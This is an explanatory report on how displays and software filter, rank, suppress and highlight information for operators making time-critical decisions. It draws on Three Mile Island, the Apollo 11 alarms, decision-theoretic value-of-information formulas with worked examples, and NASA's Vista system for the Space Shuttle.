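# Filtering and ranking information for operators who must decide quickly

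## Why can more information make an urgent decision worse?

Filtering and ranking information for operators is a branch of human factors engineering, which fits machines and procedures to the people who use them. An operator monitors a system and must decide what to do when something goes wrong. Modern systems present operators with hundreds or thousands of readings, alarms and messages, often more than anyone could read before it is too late to act. Designers therefore build displays and software that omit some items, put some first, delay some and highlight some. An accident at an American nuclear power station in 1979 shows why this is needed.

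### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania correctly opened to release pressure but then failed to close. Reactor cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had shut because a light on their panel had gone out, but its going out meant only that the control system had sent the signal to shut the valve. A rising water level also misled them, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor core overheated and was severely damaged.

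More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way of suppressing the unimportant ones, according to the President's Commission on the accident. A second inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, examined the alarms more closely. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, a research report published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2000, summarises its findings. The alarms were in almost random places, and some important ones were out of the operators' direct view and sounded the same as trivial ones. A single button silenced every sound and stopped every light from flashing.

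A draft chapter that Cornell (1979), staff director of the Rogovin inquiry, sent to reviewers describes the alarms in the Three Mile Island control room. There were over 750, with no order of importance among them. For some time the operators acknowledged none of them and left the horns sounding, because they feared losing track of which alarms had come on and which had cleared. The computer's alarm printer typed one line every four seconds and at one point ran more than two hours behind, so a line printed then had waited behind some 1,800 others. An operator could bring the printer up to date only by erasing the waiting alarms from the computer's memory.

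*Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) quotes an operator who said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." It also quotes a flight controller who was on duty when lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft. All the alarm lights came on together, and the controller said they were "absolutely no help at all".

Cornell's draft treats the alarms as one source of confusion among several, and puts more weight on the misleading valve light, the operators' training and the emergency procedures. Some useful instruments were also hard to reach. Those for the tank that collects water from the relief valve were behind the main panel, a walk of about 50 feet. But one telling reading, the temperature of the valve's discharge pipe, was available throughout. The operators checked it periodically and saw figures as high as 285°F, but explained them away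 because a neighbouring valve had leaked for months and kept the pipe warm. A shift supervisor who came in almost two hours after the start noticed that the pipe was about 25 degrees hotter than its neighbour's, and drew the right conclusion.

### Free information and the cost of reading it

The complaint about the panel looks odd from the standpoint of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. For an ideal reasoner, information that takes no time, effort or money to get and use never lowers the expected quality of a decision. Before looking at a new item, the reasoner has some best action in mind. After looking, the reasoner can still take that action, and will switch only if the item makes another action look better. Averaged over everything the item might show, the result is at least as good as before, although a true reading can still mislead in a single unlucky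 case.

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) begins from this result. Horvitz and Barry wrote the paper in 1995, while building displays for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines, and it went online in 2013. They point out that a computer that already holds a sensor reading can usually display it without using extra resources, but reading it takes a person time and sometimes causes confusion.

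An operator has to look at an item, at least briefly, to find out that it is useless. An ideal reasoner does this instantly, but people mostly take in and work on one thing at a time, so every extra item lengthens the search. Horvitz and Barry cite laboratory work from 1961 in which people performed tasks more slowly when they had more information to consider, and faster when experimenters removed the irrelevant part.

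Working memory, the small store in which a person holds items while thinking about them, sets a further limit. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at five to nine "chunks". A chunk is whatever the person treats as one unit, such as a single digit or a familiar pattern of gauges. Miller's figure has mostly been superseded. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued for a capacity of about four chunks when experimenters stop people from rehearsing or regrouping the items. A 1965 study that Horvitz and Barry cite found that people in distracting surroundings could not retain and reason about more than two concepts at once.

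In 1985 simulator experiments that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews, control room crews detected 81 percent of events that came early in a scenario but only 51 percent of those that came late. By then the crews were also dealing with earlier problems, so the number of alarms may not explain the whole drop. Overloaded operators may also look in the wrong places. During normal operation, it makes sense to check largely unrelated readings. Once a fault appears, operators learn more from readings that should move together, but those who expect no trouble can be slow to switch.

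A dense display can still be useful. Woods and colleagues give the example of Jerry Ehman, a radio astronomer who in 1977 spotted a possible signal from space in a printout of letters and digits, 50 columns wide, and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The page looks like gibberish to an outsider, but Ehman knew what the characters stood for and what ordinary background looked like. He also didn't have to decide quickly, as a reactor operator might.

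An experiment on time pressure showed that the form of the data matters as well as the amount. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 students to tell which of four states a simulated system was in from the values of four variables. Half the students saw the values as digits, and the other half saw them combined into the shape of a polygon. The experimenters then limited viewing time to 100, 50 and 25 percent of the average time each student had needed late in training.

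| Time allowed | Correct with digits | Correct with polygon |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (training) | 98% | 93% |
| 100% of own average | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | 80% |
| 25% | 58% | 73% |

Halving the viewing time made almost no difference. Halving it again wrecked performance with digits, which people have to read one by one, but did much less harm with the polygon, even though the polygon group had less time (about 0.6 seconds against 0.9). Polygon users made most of their mistakes on borderline cases, where a small difference in one value determined the answer. The percentages will not carry over to a control room, because the task involved only four variables and about a second of viewing. But the sudden collapse with digits matters because a display's performance under moderate time pressure may be a poor guide to its performance under severe pressure.

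### When delay has a price

A decision is time-critical if its outcome gets markedly worse the longer the operator delays. An ordinary decision can wait hours or days with little added loss, but losses from delaying a time-critical one start to rise within minutes or seconds, often after a short period when waiting does little harm. For instance, if a propellant fault appeared during a Space Shuttle engine burn, continuing could destroy the engine, while stopping too soon could leave the Shuttle short of the speed it needed.

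An invented example shows how the curve changes what is worth reading. Suppose a wrong action results in a loss of 100 whenever the operator takes it. With the right action, the loss is zero if the operator acts within 20 seconds of the fault, 10 at 40 seconds and 40 at 60 seconds. The information already on the screen gives the operator an 80 percent chance of choosing correctly. Reading one more page of data would raise that to 95 percent but take 20 seconds.

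| Time since the fault | Expected loss, acting now | Expected loss, reading first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 | 5 |
| 20 seconds | 20 | 14.5 |
| 40 seconds | 28 | 43 |

The page is equally accurate in every row, but reading it is well worthwhile at the start and does more harm than good at 40 seconds. Horvitz and Barry turned this kind of comparison into formulas that a computer can apply to live data.

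### What a system can do with an item

When a pump stops, an operator may receive one alarm for the stopped pump, another for the resulting low flow, and a status message that a standby pump has started. A designer who does not want to show all three the same way has four options.

*Filtering* means choosing which of the available items reach the operator. The designer might leave the standby message off the screen, for example. *Prioritisation* means ordering those items by place, colour, sound or list position, so that the stopped pump comes first and the standby message last. *Suppression*, usually called inhibition in aviation, means holding back a particular alert under stated conditions. For example, the low-flow alarm stays silent while the stopped-pump alarm is active, because it would add nothing. *Highlighting* means making some items stand out while leaving the rest in view, such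 as by showing the stopped pump in a brighter colour on the full diagram.

Writers on alarms often use "filtering" and "suppression" interchangeably, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes them. Operators can call up a suppressed alarm, and the system can bring it back if plant conditions change, whereas a filtered alarm is unavailable. Retrieving a suppressed alarm takes effort when time is short, and a ranked list still contains the unimportant items, which the operator has to scan past.

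Designers can fix these choices in advance or leave them to software while the system runs. At Three Mile Island they left almost nothing to the software, and each alarm's priority stayed the same whatever was happening in the reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms at the design stage but never resolved it.

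Software can make a simple choice at run time based on what the plant is doing. Low pressure in some part of a plant may deserve an alarm in normal operation but be quite ordinary during start-up, so the software can withhold the alarm during start-up, following a rule that people wrote beforehand. A display manager, which is software that decides what to show, in how much detail and when, can go further and respond to its own estimate of what has gone wrong. Engineers can take their time examining a fixed layout, but they have to foresee the situations in which people will use it. A layout that changes can suit the situation better, but the operator may lose time finding things that have moved.

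### False alarms and misses

Any rule for deciding what deserves attention can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong or miss real trouble. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because most alarms compare a reading with a threshold, and readings fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. A threshold close to the normal value catches faults early but also triggers alarms for harmless fluctuations. Moving it further away prevents those false alarms but causes the rule to miss some faults.

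The alarm on the discharge pipe at Three Mile Island was set at 200°F. An old leak had kept the pipe at about 180°F, which left only a small gap between a reading caused by the leak and one that signaled an emergency. Cornell's draft suggests the operators believed a stuck-open valve would heat the pipe to more than 500°F, so even 285°F looked harmless to them. In fact, a stuck-open valve could not heat the pipe much above 300°F.

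Signal detection theory distinguishes between criterion and sensitivity. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person or device requires before declaring that something is wrong. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a real disturbance from routine fluctuation. Changing the criterion reduces one type of error, false alarms or misses, but increases the other. Better sensitivity can reduce both, and designers can sometimes achieve it by comparing several related sensors. Operators can make the same comparison by eye, but this takes time.

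An alarm system and its operator make such judgements one after the other, so the best setting for the alarm alone may not be the best for the two together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that if designers set the alarm to catch every possible disturbance, the many false alarms make operators trust it less and demand more evidence before they believe the next one. A filter involves the same compromise, since a strict one will sometimes hide an item that matters and a lenient one lets the clutter back in. The people affected include flight controllers, pilots, operators of power stations and chemical plants, hospital staff, and those who must check an AI system's recommendation before anyone acts on it.

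## How can a computer work out which data an operator needs to see?

To calculate whether a reading is worth the time it takes to read, a computer needs estimates of what may be wrong with the system, how each action would turn out, and what the operator will do with the data. Horvitz and Barry's formulas combine these estimates into a score for a display.

### Scoring a display by the action it leads to

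Experts first list the possible states of the system, such as a fuel leak or a faulty sensor, and the possible actions. For each combination of an action A, a state H and a delay t, they supply a utility, u(A, H, t), a number that measures how good the outcome would be. For the Shuttle, Horvitz and Barry had an expert estimate how the risk of damaging an engine or blowing it apart grew over the first five seconds if a burn continued after a propellant failure. The utilities also had to reflect the relative importance of unlike things, such as engine damage and the share of the planned speed that the burn had achieved.

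The computer calculates the probability of each state using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The network lets it work back from readings to their likely causes. The Shuttle network covered both sensor and engine failures. For instance, if a gauge shows a quantity rising when it can only fall, the gauge is probably broken.

The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability of each state:

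V(A, t) = Σ p(H | all the evidence) × u(A, H, t), summed over the states H

The action with the highest V is the best one on all the evidence. The computer then sets aside everything except the items on the screen, D, recalculates the probabilities, and finds the action that looks best on those items alone. Call this best(D). It is what an expert who saw only the screen would do. The computer now returns to the full evidence and scores best(D) against that. It does the same for a display with one more item, e, and the difference between the two scores is the expected value of revealed information (EVRI):

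EVRI(e) = V(best(D + e)) − V(best(D))

An item that would not change what the operator does has an EVRI of zero, however alarming or unusual it is. This is the case, for example, when the operator would stop the engine with or without seeing the item.

Decision analysts had long used a similar quantity, the expected value of information, for tests not yet carried out, which meant averaging over all the results a test might give. A display manager already has the reading, so it can score the actual reading.

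EVRI leaves out reading time. The net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI) includes it, with t(D) as the time an expert needs to read display D:

NEVRI(e) = V(best(D + e), t(D + e)) − V(best(D), t(D))

The delay also enters the choice of best action, because an action that is right after ten seconds may be wrong after twenty.

### A worked example

Here is an invented example. During an engine burn a gauge shows low pressure. Either the engine is failing or the sensor is faulty, and an engineer must stop the burn or continue it. The utilities are:

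| Action | Engine failure | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 80 | 40 |
| Continue | 0 | 100 |

The probability of engine failure is 0.7 based on the pressure reading alone. The computer also has the trend, a record of how the pressure has changed, which looks like the output of a broken sensor. The probability of failure falls to 0.1 when the computer uses all the evidence, including the trend.

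| Evidence | Probability of failure | Expected utility of stopping | Expected utility of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure only | 0.7 | 68 | 30 |
| Pressure and trend | 0.1 | 44 | 90 |

An engineer who sees only the pressure will stop the burn, which seems to be worth 68 but is worth 44 given all the evidence. An engineer who also sees the trend will continue the burn, which is worth 90. The EVRI of the trend is therefore 90 − 44 = 46.

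Now suppose the trend takes 10 seconds to read and each second of delay lowers the result by 2 points, whatever the engineer does. Continuing is then worth 70, and the NEVRI is 70 − 44 = 26. If each second lowers the result by 5 points, continuing is worth 40, the NEVRI is −4, and the trend should stay hidden. The NEVRI is zero when the loss is 4.6 points a second.

The second result looks odd because the computer hides the evidence and lets the engineer stop the burn, even though it has worked out that the burn should continue. The computer could instead show a one-word recommendation, which would take far less than ten seconds to read. Horvitz and Barry's software did also recommend actions, but an engineer needs data to check a recommendation. Horvitz and Barry knew that their models might be incomplete and that an engineer would sometimes understand a problem better than the computer.

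A large change in belief can be worthless if it doesn't change what the operator should do. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first published in 1991) gives a rule for problems with two states and two actions. A person should act when the probability of trouble exceeds C/(C + B), where C is the loss from acting needlessly and B is the benefit of acting when the trouble is real. In the example, C is 60 and B is 80, so the engineer should stop the burn when the probability of failure is above about 0.43. A reading that lowered the probability from 0.7 to 0.5 would be worth nothing because the engineer should still stop the burn, but one that lowered it from 0.45 to 0.40 would be worth 4 points because the engineer should then let the burn continue.

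EVRI can also be negative before any penalty for time is subtracted. Suppose the computer holds a third item, a temperature reading, and all three together put the probability of failure at 0.9. Stopping is then worth 76 and continuing is worth 10. Showing the trend without the temperature would switch the engineer from stopping to continuing, a loss of 66 points even though the trend is accurate.

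### Predicting what a less expert operator will do

EVRI and NEVRI are for an expert who reasons exactly as the network does and only needs time to read. A trainee may see the right data and still choose the wrong action. For real operators Horvitz and Barry define the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), which replaces the single best action with a forecast of what this person is likely to do:

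EVDI(e) = Σ p(A | D + e) × V(A, t(D + e)) − Σ p(A | D) × V(A, t(D)), summed over the actions A

Here p(A | D) is the probability that the operator takes action A after seeing display D. The scores V still come from the expert network and the full evidence.

Suppose a novice in the invented example continues the burn with probability 0.6 after seeing the trend and 0.1 without it. Without the trend, the novice's decision is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 44 = 48.6. With it, the decision is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 44 = 71.6. Subtracting 20 for the delay, at 2 points a second, leaves 51.6. The EVDI is therefore 3 for the novice, compared with 26 for the expert with the same item and delay penalty.

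The forecast requires a model of the operator. Horvitz and Barry first considered having expert trainers estimate directly what trainees would do with each set of readings, but that would have meant analysing a great many situations, and it was easier to model what trainees believed. The trainers removed from the expert network the finer distinctions and connections that a trainee would not know about, and re-estimated the probabilities. The smaller network gave the beliefs that a person at that level of training would probably form from a given display. Tests indicated that these networks performed like users at some level of training.

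Predicting operators' actions from their beliefs required a further assumption. One version assumed that operators choose whatever looks best by their own beliefs and preferences. A more cautious version assumed only that they are more likely to choose an action the better it looks to them. Horvitz and Barry thought EVDI was most promising for training and preferred EVRI for live missions, where experts made the decisions. They also worried about how much work the user models required.

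### Too many possible displays

In principle, the computer should calculate the NEVRI of every possible display and show the one with the highest. But twenty readings can form about a million different displays, and forty more than a trillion, while new data keep arriving.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied the closely related problem of choosing which sensors to consult, or which medical tests to run, before anyone knows the results. They proved that finding the best set is among the hardest problems in a class called NP^PP, even in fairly simple networks without loops. Computer scientists believe these problems are much harder than NP-complete problems, for which nobody has a fast general method. The proof doesn't apply directly to EVRI, because a display manager already has the results. Krause and Guestrin also found an efficient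 exact method for chains, such as successive readings from one sensor.

Horvitz and Barry propose several shortcuts. In the simplest, the computer hides each reading in turn, with all the others still displayed, and calculates how much worse the decision would become. It can then highlight the most valuable readings with stronger colour and leave everything else in view. This method fails when readings duplicate each other. If two gauges both reveal a fault, hiding either one changes nothing, so both score zero.

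A computer that starts with a sparse display and adds one item at a time has the opposite problem. Suppose two readings in the engine example each lower the probability of failure from 0.7 to 0.5, and together lower it to 0.3. Neither alone would change the engineer's action, so the computer would add neither, even though the pair is worth 18 points. Heckerman and colleagues describe the same problem in medical diagnosis, where no single test may seem worth its cost although two together are. As a partial remedy, they rank the tests by individual value, then evaluate the top two as a group, the top three, and so on. With twenty tests, this means checking twenty groups instead of a million. But the problem may not matter much in practice. They cite a 1968 study in which looking one step ahead did no significant harm to the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

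Engineers can also group related readings beforehand, so that the computer only has to decide whether to add a whole group to a standard core display. Trends are a natural group. They help expose faulty sensors, but the main screen for the Shuttle's propulsion systems traditionally left them out.

Another shortcut is to find a minimal sufficient set, the smallest set of readings that leads to the same action as the full evidence. This requires no estimate of reading time. But the computer picks the readings to fit a conclusion it has already reached, so if that conclusion is wrong, the operator has little chance of noticing from the display. Horvitz and Barry suggest also giving the operator an easy way to call up other readings.

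### Readers who draw conclusions from what is missing

Operators who know that a computer has selected their data may learn something from the selection itself. Guo and Spiess (2026) examine how much difference this makes in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, an algorithm has all the features of a case, such as the contents of a patient's file, and passes at most a fixed number of them to the person making the decision. They call this highlighting, but it is filtering as this report uses the term, because the person sees none of the other features.

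A naive reader accepts the displayed values and fills in the rest from general knowledge, without asking why the algorithm chose those items. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and also draws conclusions from which items were chosen. The imagined expert behind EVRI is naive in this sense, because best(D) depends on the displayed values and not on how the algorithm chose them.

One of their examples shows how far apart the two can be. A case has two features. The first is 0 or 1 and the second is 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm may show only one feature. It shows the first if the sum of the two is odd and the second if the sum is even. A sophisticated reader can always work out both. If the screen shows that the first feature is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second must be 0. A naive reader infers nothing from which feature is shown and has to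 guess the hidden one. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second feature. Replacing the 9 with ever larger odd numbers widens the gap without limit.

The best rule for sophisticated readers is also hard to compute. Guo and Spiess prove that finding it is NP-hard, even if every feature is a yes or no and the algorithm may show only one. The choice of feature works as a code, so finding the best rule means sorting cases into groups that share a message. The proof shows that a method that always did this quickly could also quickly solve a clustering problem already known to be NP-hard. For naive readers, a computer can try every permitted set of features for each case, which is manageable if it shows only a few. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

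When yes-or-no features are independent, the best rule for a naive reader is to show whatever departs furthest from its expected value. Suppose there are very many features, each has a 20 percent chance of being "yes", and the screen has room for a tenth of them. By the paper's formulas, the average squared error per feature is 0.144 if the screen always shows the same features, 0.096 if it shows a naive reader the most surprising ones, and 0.08 if the reader is sophisticated.

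This rule fails when features are related, and an extra true item can then mislead. In another of their examples, two features are never both "yes" and the other three combinations are equally likely. When both are "no", showing one of them makes a naive reader raise the estimated chance that the other is "yes" from a third to a half, and the total error is larger than if nothing were shown. Showing both would remove the error completely, but an algorithm that adds one item at a time and stops when the next one doesn't help would stop before showing both.

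### The housing simulation

Guo and Spiess then tried their rules on data from the American Housing Survey, covering 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. They described each home by 44 characteristics, including the market value its owner reported. The reader never saw this value and had to estimate it, along with any other characteristics the algorithm left out. The market value counted for half of the error score and the other characteristics for the other half. Showing the reader nothing gives a score of 1, and lower scores are better.

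This was a simulation without human subjects. The "reader" was a statistical model that updated its estimates from whatever the algorithm revealed.

| Characteristics shown | Same list for every home | Chosen separately for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.160 |
| All 43 except the value | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Both columns use step-by-step selection, in which the algorithm repeatedly adds the characteristic that most reduces the error, given those already chosen. Up to ten well-chosen characteristics did better than all 43. With no limit on the number, the algorithm typically stopped at 25, when adding more would not help, and scored 0.132. Showing each home's ten most unusual characteristics scored 0.460, worse than the best fixed list of ten. Showing an operator the most abnormal readings could fail in the same way in a plant where many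 readings move together.

Guo and Spiess attribute the selective display's advantage over the full display to noise. Some characteristics have little to do with a home's value, and revealing them can move the estimate away from the true value. But the algorithm could identify which ones did so only because it measured the actual error for each home, using the value it hid from the reader. A display manager in a control room has no access to the true fault when it chooses what to show. EVRI compares actions by their probable results given the full evidence. No selection can beat the full display on that measure for an expert who loses no time by reading, because the full display leads to the best action by definition.

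The simulated reader also read 43 items as quickly and accurately as ten, so the case for a shorter display in an emergency still depends on human reading time and confusion, which the simulation left out. The simulation's more useful result for display designers is the difference between the two columns at the same number of items, although the algorithm's knowledge of the true value probably increases that difference too.

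### Learning from past decisions what people already use

Pruning an expert network is laborious and depends on a trainer's judgement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, start from people's recorded decisions instead. Their reasoning is that if people use a piece of information, their decisions will vary with it. They define the value of a signal to a person as

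R(the person's decisions + the signal) − R(the person's decisions)

where R is the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could get from the items in brackets. To estimate it, a computer learns to predict the true outcome from the recorded decisions alone, then from the decisions and the signal together, and compares the payoffs of the best actions under each. A value near zero means that the signal is irrelevant or that people already use it. The method requires records of many past cases with known outcomes, which are scarce for rare emergencies. A second version of the measure applies to a single value in a single case, which is closer to EVRI.

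Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people recruited online, each of whom estimated the prices of 12 houses and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The experiment compared two AI models of nearly equal accuracy. One could add more to human judgement because it used two features that the experimenters had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. The other used only features that people could understand. The first model reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.96 points for the second.

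Some participants also saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction, and some of them saw highlighting on the features that carried information people tended to miss. With the first model, participants who saw the highlighting improved by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for those who saw the same explanation without highlighting and 5.96 for those who saw no explanation. With the second model, which had less to add, participants who saw the highlighting improved by only 5.31 points. The experimenters acknowledge that they built the missing information into the task, and pricing houses is very different from handling an emergency. Still, real people made these decisions, and choosing what to highlight by its value to them helped when there was something for them to learn.

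A second analysis shows why an item's value to an ideal reader can mislead a designer. Guo and colleagues reanalysed judgements by 5,524 people about whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of all the useful information available, and unaided people's decisions contained about 15 percent. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30 percent, so people didn't use most of the information in the predictions. EVRI would have overrated the predictions, while EVDI could have allowed for this loss, given a good model of these people.

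*ComplLLM* (2026) extends the approach to text by training a language model to point out relevant information that the existing decisions have not used.

### Wrong models, doubtful utilities and unpredictable readers

All of these measures score a display using the computer's probabilities, so the scores don't show when those probabilities are wrong. In the engine example, suppose the network omits a kind of engine failure that produces the same trend as a broken sensor, and the true probability of failure is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Stopping is then worth 60 and continuing 50. The computer calculates that showing the trend gains 46 points when it actually loses 10. If engineers had built the Three Mile Island operators' mistaken belief about the discharge pipe's temperature into a network, it would have treated a reading of 285°F as evidence against an open valve, and a display manager might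 have hidden the reading. Woods and colleagues doubt that a computer can determine in advance which data are relevant at all, because the meaning of a reading depends on its context.

The housing study gives some idea of how much a slightly wrong model can hurt accuracy. On artificial homes generated from the statistical model, sophisticated readers had an error of 0.229, against 0.271 for naive readers, when the algorithm chose three characteristics. On the real homes, which the model fits only approximately, the sophisticated readers did worse, with an error of 0.264 against 0.249. Drawing conclusions from why an item is missing requires a more accurate picture of the world than reading the items shown.

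The utilities can matter as much as the probabilities. If stopping the burn because of a faulty sensor were nearly harmless, with a utility of 95 instead of 40, the engineer should stop with or without the trend, and the trend's EVRI would fall from 46 to zero. The loss from delay may be even harder to estimate, and in the example the right display changes when that loss is somewhere between 4 and 5 points a second. A designer can at least check whether the same items stay on the screen across the plausible range of values. For cases where nobody can agree on the utilities, Guo and colleagues offer a formal version of this check, which tests whether one source of information is better than another under every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Some uses of EVRI need less precision. For example, Horvitz and Barry suggest showing an extra item whenever it would change the best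 action, with a rough allowance for urgency or none.

EVDI depends on forecasts of human behaviour, and small errors in those forecasts can reverse the decision to show or hide information. If the probability that the novice in the example continues the burn after seeing the trend is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the EVDI falls from 3 to −1.6 and the trend should stay hidden.

Experiments suggest that many people, though not all, are naive readers. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six random numbers. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and a computer then showed them mainly numbers that agreed with the guess. They knew this rule, so they could have allowed for the missing numbers, but many just averaged what they saw. Sixty percent of participants typically either gave the exactly rational answer or ignored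 the hidden numbers completely, much like Guo and Spiess's sophisticated and naive readers. Making the arithmetic harder led more people to ignore the hidden numbers, even though these were no harder to infer. An on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half.

*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of such neglect in an investment game. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders tended to hide unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Operators who train often on one system may get that kind of feedback, but those busy with a hard problem may be more like Enke's participants who had the harder arithmetic.

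A sophisticated operator can also misjudge why data is hidden. In the engine example, the computer may hide the trend because it would change nothing, or because there is no longer time to read it. If the hidden trend points to a faulty sensor, an engineer who assumes the first reason will be wrongly confident in stopping the burn. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a related effect among clinicians using an AI that withheld some of its predictions. When the AI withheld a prediction, the clinicians missed more of the conditions that were present than they would have without the AI, even though they knew it was leaving those judgements to them. This happened among clinicians who were new to AI but not among those with experience of it, so a display manager that accurately predicts how one group will respond may be wrong about the other.

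## What did NASA's Mission Control build, and what did it learn?

During a crewed spaceflight, flight controllers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston monitor the spacecraft and advise the astronauts when something goes wrong. In the 1990s they tried software that selected and ranked information for them, including a system that Horvitz and Barry helped build. But controllers had already been filtering alarms for decades, using handwritten lists and listening to one another.

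### The 1202 alarm on Apollo 11

On July 20, 1969, Apollo 11's lunar module was about 33,500 feet above the Moon when its computer raised a 1202 alarm, which Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin had not seen in their simulations. According to the transcript in NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal*, Armstrong reported the alarm and then asked Houston what it meant. About half a minute after his first report, Houston replied that the landing could continue.

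The same code could stand for a trivial problem or for one that called for an immediate abort, according to a controller whom Woods and colleagues quote. The controllers had therefore written rules for responding to alarms. They could ignore some alarms that came up only once, and even some that kept coming back, as long as the other indicators looked healthy. Other alarms required an abort the first time they came up. Woods and colleagues use the case to illustrate context sensitivity, the idea that what a datum means depends on the other data, the situation and the operator's aims.

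The rules came out of a mistake in a rehearsal before the flight. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for the guidance computer, called off a simulated landing because of a 1201 alarm, when it could safely have continued. The flight director, Gene Kranz, told Bales to write down every alarm the computer could raise, and Bales gave the job to Jack Garman, an engineer who supported him from a back room. Garman kept the handwritten list under the glass of the console (collectSPACE, 2016). When the real alarm came, Garman knew at once that it signaled a temporary overload and told Bales. But nobody had told Aldrin, who was monitoring the computer in the lunar module, which alarms were safe to ignore. He later called this a flaw in communications.

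Eyles, one of the computer's programmers, explains the overload in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*. An electrical mismatch in the rendezvous radar's connection flooded the computer with meaningless signals, which took up about 13 percent of its time. The landing programs left about that much time free, and 10 percent or less when Aldrin called up an extra display. Unfinished jobs piled up until the computer had no room for another, so it raised the alarm and restarted. The restart kept the essential jobs and discarded the rest, including Aldrin's extra display.

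This cleared the overload after the first two alarms. But later in the descent the essential jobs alone needed too much of the computer's time, and three more alarms came within 42 seconds, according to the times in the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969). Houston said "go" each time. Armstrong recalled that the alarms kept the crew's attention inside the cockpit when they would normally have been studying the landing site. So even alarms that the controllers correctly dismissed took up the astronauts' time.

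### Vista

In 1991, NASA and the aerospace company Rockwell began the Vista project to help the controllers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion. The controllers' main screen showed two large engines and three groups of small thrusters in one cluttered, unchanging display.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, by Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, describes the first prototype, Vista-I. Each propulsion system had a panel that stayed in the same part of the screen but could grow or shrink. When the left engine probably had a fault, its panel expanded to show more data, and a small button for that engine flashed red. Two lists of possible faults also appeared, one ranked by probability and the other by probability multiplied by the harm from delay. To take invented numbers, a fault with a 60 percent probability and a harm of 2 would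 score 1.2 on the second list, below a fault with a 10 percent probability and a harm of 50, which would score 5. Clicking on a fault brought up the relevant trend graphs.

Vista-II, which Barry, Horvitz and colleagues describe in *Vista Goes Online*, ran on Mission Control's workstations and read live telemetry, the measurements that the Shuttle sent to the ground. In each cycle, the program collected the sensor values, translated them into categories such as low, nominal or high, and entered these into two copies of a Bayesian network, one for each large engine. If any category had changed since the last cycle, the program recalculated the probability of every fault.

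Because the network covered sensor faults, it could use duplicate sensors. For example, two sensors measured the pressure in a helium tank, and if only one reading fell, a broken sensor became more likely. Barry and colleagues considered diagnosis fairly straightforward for an experienced controller with a full set of sensors. It was much harder after an earlier failure had disabled many of the main sensors, which happened often. The network then used secondary sensors and the general likelihood of each fault.

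The program then scored four actions by their expected utility: continuing the burn, stopping it, switching to the backup arrangement for an engine failure, or switching to the one for a propellant failure. The utilities came from surveys of the controllers who monitored these burns, and reflected what experienced controllers felt was the right response. They also depended on whether the burn was critical, whether it had to reach a minimum target and what the backup systems could still do, which the controller entered through menus. The program displayed the scores as bars and left the choice to the controller.

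It also chose between summary and detailed panels. An engine's summary panel showed only pressures, temperatures and quantities for the main tanks, while the detailed panel showed all the available data. The summary diagnosis had a bar for each group of related faults, and the detailed diagnosis had a bar for each fault. The detailed version replaced the summary in the same place on the screen when the probability of any fault passed a threshold. This rule was cruder than EVRI because it didn't account for whether the details would change the controller's decision.

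Controllers set that threshold with a slider. A second slider set the probability at which the program stopped updating its diagnosis and its scores for the actions. Barry and colleagues included this freeze because some faults produce a clear pattern at first and then start to look like something else, and they considered the first diagnosis better in such cases. But the freeze could also preserve a mistaken diagnosis or leave out a second fault that developed later. Controllers could override the program's choice of panels at any time, using buttons for more or less detail and a menu that listed every display.

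| Version | Main features | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vista-I | Panels that grow and shrink; faults ranked by probability and urgency | Prototype, by 1992 |
| Vista-II | Live telemetry; four scored actions; thresholds set by the user | In service in 1993, according to Horvitz and Barry |
| Vista-III | Colour highlighting of critical readings, chosen by EVRI | Prototype in 1995; certification expected within a year |

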